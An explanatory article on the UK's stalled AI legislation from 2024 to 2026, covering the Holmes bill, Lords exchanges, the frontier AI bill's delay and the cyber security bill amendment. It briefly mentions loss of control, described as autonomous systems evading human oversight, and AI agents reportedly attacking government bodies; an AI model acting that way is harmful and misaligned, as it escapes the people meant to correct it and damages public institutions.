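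He also doubts that the existing regulators can do the job. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes (2026) noted that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which an applicant might hope would act on biased software, had worked on a frozen budget for over a decade. An AI Authority could draw attention to that problem, but nothing in his bill would give the commission more money. He cites a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator. According to Clement-Jones, the question was about a regulator with enforcement powers, but clause 1 gives the Authority none.

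Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, argued against the bill at second reading in 2024. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), she rejected the idea of an AI authority and warned against rushing into overly specific law for a general-purpose technology. Her main fear was that extensive rules could harm competition by entrenching the biggest technology firms, which can afford to comply, and that those firms might come to shape the regulator's decisions (regulatory capture). She did want safety tests for the riskiest models, stronger powers for existing regulators and new copyright law, so her position was quite close to Labour's when it took office.

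The worry about cost applies most clearly to clause 4, since a corner shop that used a chatbot to write its adverts would need an AI officer. In the June 2025 employment debate (Hansard, *Employment Rights Bill*, 2025), Lord Sharpe of Epsom, speaking for the Conservative front bench, objected to compulsory AI officers. He thought the AI amendments as a group were too rigid for a fast-changing technology and risked duplicating data protection law. Regulatory capture seems at least as great a danger with a frontier AI bill, because officials would deal with a few very rich companies and depend on them for technical knowledge.

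Holmes's Authority would have left health, defence and the media to their own regulators, so it was not the single AI regulator that other critics opposed. Lord Markham, a Conservative, said in 2026 that no single regulator could act across those fields. Lord Harper, another Conservative, also opposed a single regulator but wanted a short law obliging the existing ones to adopt common principles. Camrose had expected to need roughly such a law, and it would have met much of Holmes's case at a lower cost to small firms.

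### The debate of 4 June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Holmes secured an hour's debate on the case for a cross-sector AI bill. By then Jones had left the government, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra held a joint post in the same two departments. When Holmes asked for such a bill in November 2025, Lloyd told him that Britain regulated AI under existing law (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). In the June debate, Holmes said he could make the case in a word, "Yes", and then described young people who didn't know that AI had rejected them for jobs.

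Several speakers focused more on the frontier AI bill. According to Hansard (2026), Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked when the government would launch its consultation and whether it would regulate AI at the point of development. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, also Labour, asked why ministers had dropped the promise of binding rules. He cited Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its dangerous capabilities, and warned that a less careful company might not do the same. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, argued instead that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to the AI Security Institute for testing showed that companies already had a commercial reason to take safety seriously. However, Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence of how other companies will act.

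Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, supported the Institute but pointed out that a government could still close it overnight. He had drafted a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill did not come up in the ballot. In July 2024, ministers had promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing.

Lloyd replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The government had written to 19 regulators in January asking for their plans, and a regulating for growth bill would create sandboxes across the economy. The sandboxes were the closest ministers came to adopting part of the Holmes bill, though without the Authority that was meant to oversee them. Lloyd praised the Institute, which had tested over 30 models, and promised it funding but not a statute. She gave no date for a consultation and did not mention a law for frontier developers. She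 ended by saying she feared she would not do justice to copyright.

Harper asked why the government had dropped its "original commitment to legislate for a cross-sector approach". Labour had promised only a law for a few developers, but Lloyd did not correct him. He answered that regulators understood their own sectors and the risks in them. That is a fair reason for rejecting the Holmes bill, but it does not explain why ministers had gone quiet about the frontier AI bill. Jones had made the same argument a year earlier and had still said that the most powerful systems needed their own legislation.

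Holmes then asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. According to Hansard, Lloyd replied that consistency was not always the most important principle, and that the regulator for "whichever market we are talking about" was well placed to apply its own duties to AI. She did not say who would do this in a field with no regulator.

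## How did the timetable slip, and what became of the bill?

Jones said in July 2024 that the consultation would come "shortly". Holmes and others kept asking when. Lord Vallance usually answered them for the next year, and Baroness Lloyd was answering by November 2025. The table lists the main replies.

| Date | Minister | Timing | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Vallance | Consultation "in due course" | Only the most advanced general-purpose models |
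| 29 April 2025 | Vallance | Consultation "later this year" | Artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI" |
| 2 July 2025 (written) | Vallance | Consultation "later this year" | "Looking at the case for legislation" to meet the manifesto commitment |
| 21 July 2025 | Vallance | Update to Parliament "in due course" | A bill that "would go across" |
| 17 November 2025 | Lloyd | Could not confirm the timing of any bill | None given |
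| 26 January 2026 | Lloyd | Would keep peers updated "should and when" a consultation came | "Any potential legislation" |

### From "in due course" to no date

Vallance gave more detail later in the October 2024 exchange, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, than in his prepared answer. He told Viscount Colville that the government was starting "an extensive consultation process over the next few months", so peers could reasonably have expected to see the consultation by early 2025. He also said the bill was "only about those general models" and would not regulate particular sectors. When Baroness Stowell worried that such rules would shut out smaller competitors, he replied that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that week that businesses needed guard-rails and some certainty.

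On 29 April 2025 Vallance finally named a year for the law. Parallel Parliament (2025) reports that when Viscount Camrose asked about its "scope, timing and purpose", Vallance indicated that it would look at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and at new cutting-edge systems. Earlier in the exchange he had mentioned superintelligence "as it arrives". In July 2024 the target had been companies already building the most powerful models. A law about systems that did not yet exist would be easier to put off, although "cutting-edge" could also cover existing models.

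A peer then asked in writing for the date of the consultation. In his reply of 2 July, also on Parallel Parliament, Vallance repeated "later this year" without giving a date. In April the government had "remain[ed] committed to bringing forward AI legislation", but now it was only looking at the case for legislation, as Jones had told the Lords three weeks earlier.

Parallel Parliament (2025) records that on 21 July Holmes said he had hoped to have the consultation for his summer reading, and Vallance offered to recommend other good books. Lord Clement-Jones then quoted Peter Kyle's own warning that hackers and fraudsters were already using AI to do harm, and asked why ministers were not moving faster. Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent but said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". Baroness Kidron remarked, in a question about public data, that the government had pushed back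 the timeline for the bill, and Vallance did not dispute it.

Google and other companies had signed a voluntary agreement not to release frontier models without a safety card, a document explaining who had tested the model and how. Colville said Google released Gemini 2.5 without one in March 2025, and asked whether this added to the pressure to put safety testing on a statutory basis. Vallance described the work of the AI Security Institute but did not answer the question.

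His remark that ministers were "now looking at an AI Bill that would go across" came in a reply to Camrose about the EU. He probably didn't mean the law Holmes wanted, although it sounds similar. In April Vallance had said that the newest models needed "cross-cutting" work because they affect every sector at once, and in July he still wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI. A bill could "go across" in that sense and still apply only to frontier developers. But he also spoke that day of a "more widespread AI Bill", whereas in October he had described a bill only about general models. He never said what the extra parts would be.

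By 17 November Jones was on the back benches. After Lloyd had told Holmes that the government did "not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions", Jones asked whether ministers were regularly stress-testing the threat from people who misuse AI. She wanted reassurance that Britain would avoid "catastrophic incidents", and asked whether the lessons would "inform any future legislation". According to Hansard, Lloyd pointed to the Institute's testing and said that its research would "continue to inform our approach", but did not mention legislation in that reply. Jones did not ask when the law she had promised would appear, and now referred to it only as "any future legislation".

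The year ended without a consultation. On 26 January 2026 Clement-Jones read Labour's manifesto pledge back to Lloyd and pointed out that, 18 months on, peers had seen "neither the promised consultation nor any draft legislation". He asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* shows that Lloyd did not contest this account of the delay and instead talked about data protection guidance, a scheme for testing AI medical devices, and help for regulators.

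### Why the bill was late

Ministers told peers that they needed time to get a bigger bill right, but this poorly explains the missing consultation. They began to talk about a broader bill only in the summer of 2025, when the consultation was already months late. Jones mentioned a "more comprehensive" bill that June, and Vallance's "more widespread" law fits that description. A broader bill does take longer to write, but governments consult partly to find out how broad a law should be, and ministers could have asked about frontier models while they thought about the rest.

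Copyright is the other reason a minister gave, or came close to giving. In November 2025 Clement-Jones asked Lloyd whether it would be extraordinary to have no bill after the talks on AI and copyright that ministers had promised during the data bill. She said it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" before those talks finished. He had asked about copyright, so she may have meant only copyright law. But Jones had told peers to expect that a comprehensive AI law would deal with the creative industries, and if ministers had joined the two subjects, safety rules for a handful of companies would have to wait until a much angrier argument ended. Copyright cannot explain the first few months, though, because the government opened a consultation on it in December 2024, which shows that it could consult on a contentious AI question when it wanted to.

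Press reports offered a different explanation, that ministers were holding back to stay in line with Donald Trump's administration. Vallance and Lloyd did not say this in any of the answers in the table, but their answers are consistent with it. In October 2024 Vallance believed the United States was "developing a regulation along similar lines to ours". Trump won the presidential election less than three weeks later, and on his first day in office he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. By July Vallance was calling AI regulation "not a domestic but a global issue", to be worked out with American and European colleagues.

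That evidence is circumstantial, but the explanation it supports fits the timing better than the others. The plan for a narrow bill lost momentum between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, a period in which American policy changed but the British ministers in charge stayed the same.

The delay began before the ministers changed. Keir Starmer moved Kyle out of DSIT in the reshuffle of September 2025, when Jones also left the government, fourteen months after the promise was made. The new ministers may have felt less bound by it, and Lloyd certainly sounded that way, but Vallance, who stayed on, had been backing away from it since the spring.

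### A new prime minister

Lloyd had spoken of future sessions, but the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 opened a new one, so ministers could no longer say that they were waiting for it. Three weeks later, in the debate that Holmes secured, Lloyd still had no date for a consultation.

By September Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and the government had abolished DSIT. Science had moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, worked from the Cabinet Office. Narayan attended cabinet, whereas Feryal Clark had held the AI brief as a minister of the lowest rank. Vallance, who had left the government in July, chaired an AI Taskforce that reported directly to Burnham.

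He did not use it to revive the frontier AI bill. In September the Guardian reported that plans for compulsory testing had lapsed. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach, having evidently heard that Narayan had sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had sent no such letter but had published an article in the Times. He added that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which presumably included a law.

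Pressure was building by then. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers wanted emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems. A researcher at Anthropic had resigned, warning that AI companies were not acting responsibly, and AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

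At the Labour conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

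John Buyers, a technology lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains on their work in Britain without a licence, but the developer is unlikely to be committing a crime. The larger problem is that copyright law does little about models trained elsewhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Most of the frontier models that British hospitals and banks use also come from abroad. The opt-out that the government had preferred in December 2024 would have removed the obstacle Narayan was relying on.

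His tone was firmer on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary", he said in a speech at Imperial College London, adding that "we won't look to law alone". The speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), relies on a comparison with the factory laws of the early nineteenth century. Narayan said those laws did little for child workers until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors with the expertise to enforce them. He concluded that institutions matter as much as statutes. But an Act of Parliament created the factory inspectors and gave them the right to enter mills, and the AI Security Institute has no such right.

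A written statement on the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), shows what that means in practice. Narayan told MPs that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own systems. He then reported that officials had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to new models before release. They succeeded, and the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was good news, but a body with a statutory right of access would not have had to negotiate.

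### AI in the cyber security bill

Narayan also said ministers were considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. He wanted to know how organisations could report near misses involving AI and how to guard against loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight.

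A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. It is meant to help establish how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refused. If an energy company used a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Smith's main objection was that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, so Monday 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to examine it.

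If Smith read the clause correctly, it contains much of what Labour had promised for frontier developers, including testing powers that Kyle's statement of July 2024 did not mention. But the frontier AI bill was meant to apply to companies because their models were the most powerful, while the cyber bill would apply to them if an essential service depended on their models. The cyber bill might therefore cover a small developer whose free model runs in a power station, but not a company testing a far more dangerous system in its own laboratory.

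Jones had promised to consult the public before bringing forward legislation. Now ministers would instead take the power first, as Lord Forsyth had suggested for copyright, and consult industry on its use afterwards.

### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee, seven of whose eleven members are Labour MPs, published its report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It praises the AI Security Institute but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a model before release, or that a company will tell it about an accident. It also does not oblige anyone to act when the Institute thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees.

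The committee found ten gaps. Ministers have no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop a release. Companies do not have to report incidents or prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and controls on their internal use of models are too weak. Whistleblowers have too little protection. The committee also asked for stronger safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall one after release.

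The committee thinks no single law would fill all of these gaps. It proposes targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, which is far more than Labour's manifesto had offered. Kyle had argued for a narrow law on economic grounds, but the committee thinks broader rules would help the economy because people will not adopt AI that they do not trust. It puts the potential gain from adoption at up to £38 billion a year in extra output.

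Burnham answered questions from Byrne on 30 November. Byrne (2026) writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the prime minister picked up many of the report's principles. Burnham read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which had arrived the day before. It warned that companies were "now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham called it "the start of a new conversation about AI", although his party had promised binding rules more than two years earlier.

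### Reynolds says no

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a national law on the BBC. He said that no one country could pass such a law, and that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he also said having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. He thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be "counter-productive". EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) notes that he defended the existing system of separate rules for each industry.

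This is hard to reconcile with the October clause, which on Smith's reading would let ministers order developers to test their models. Both are possible, though, because ministers could have that power and choose not to use it.

Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The worry is understandable, but if the government will not legislate for fear of losing the companies' goodwill, the companies will know that the Institute still depends on that goodwill.

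Labour MPs who want a law have not accepted any of this. Dawn Butler, who chairs the party's London MPs, had already made her case in November in *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI* (Butler, 2026). Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever a company builds it. Britain does this with cars and medicines.

The disagreement is about how the companies would respond. Byrne's committee concedes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction, so the real sanction is to keep them out of the British market, and Reynolds fears that they would leave it anyway. Smith cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain has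 none, so the small difference gives a rough idea of how much a law might affect releases. But these figures cover only the number of releases, and losing one model that finds security flaws could matter more than losing ten chatbots.

As an alternative, Burnham wants to work towards a global code on AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The committee also wants a convention, but alongside domestic law. Reynolds's objection would have applied equally to the original promise, because most of the companies were American in July 2024, when he was also business secretary and Jones, then one of his junior ministers, told peers that the government would legislate.
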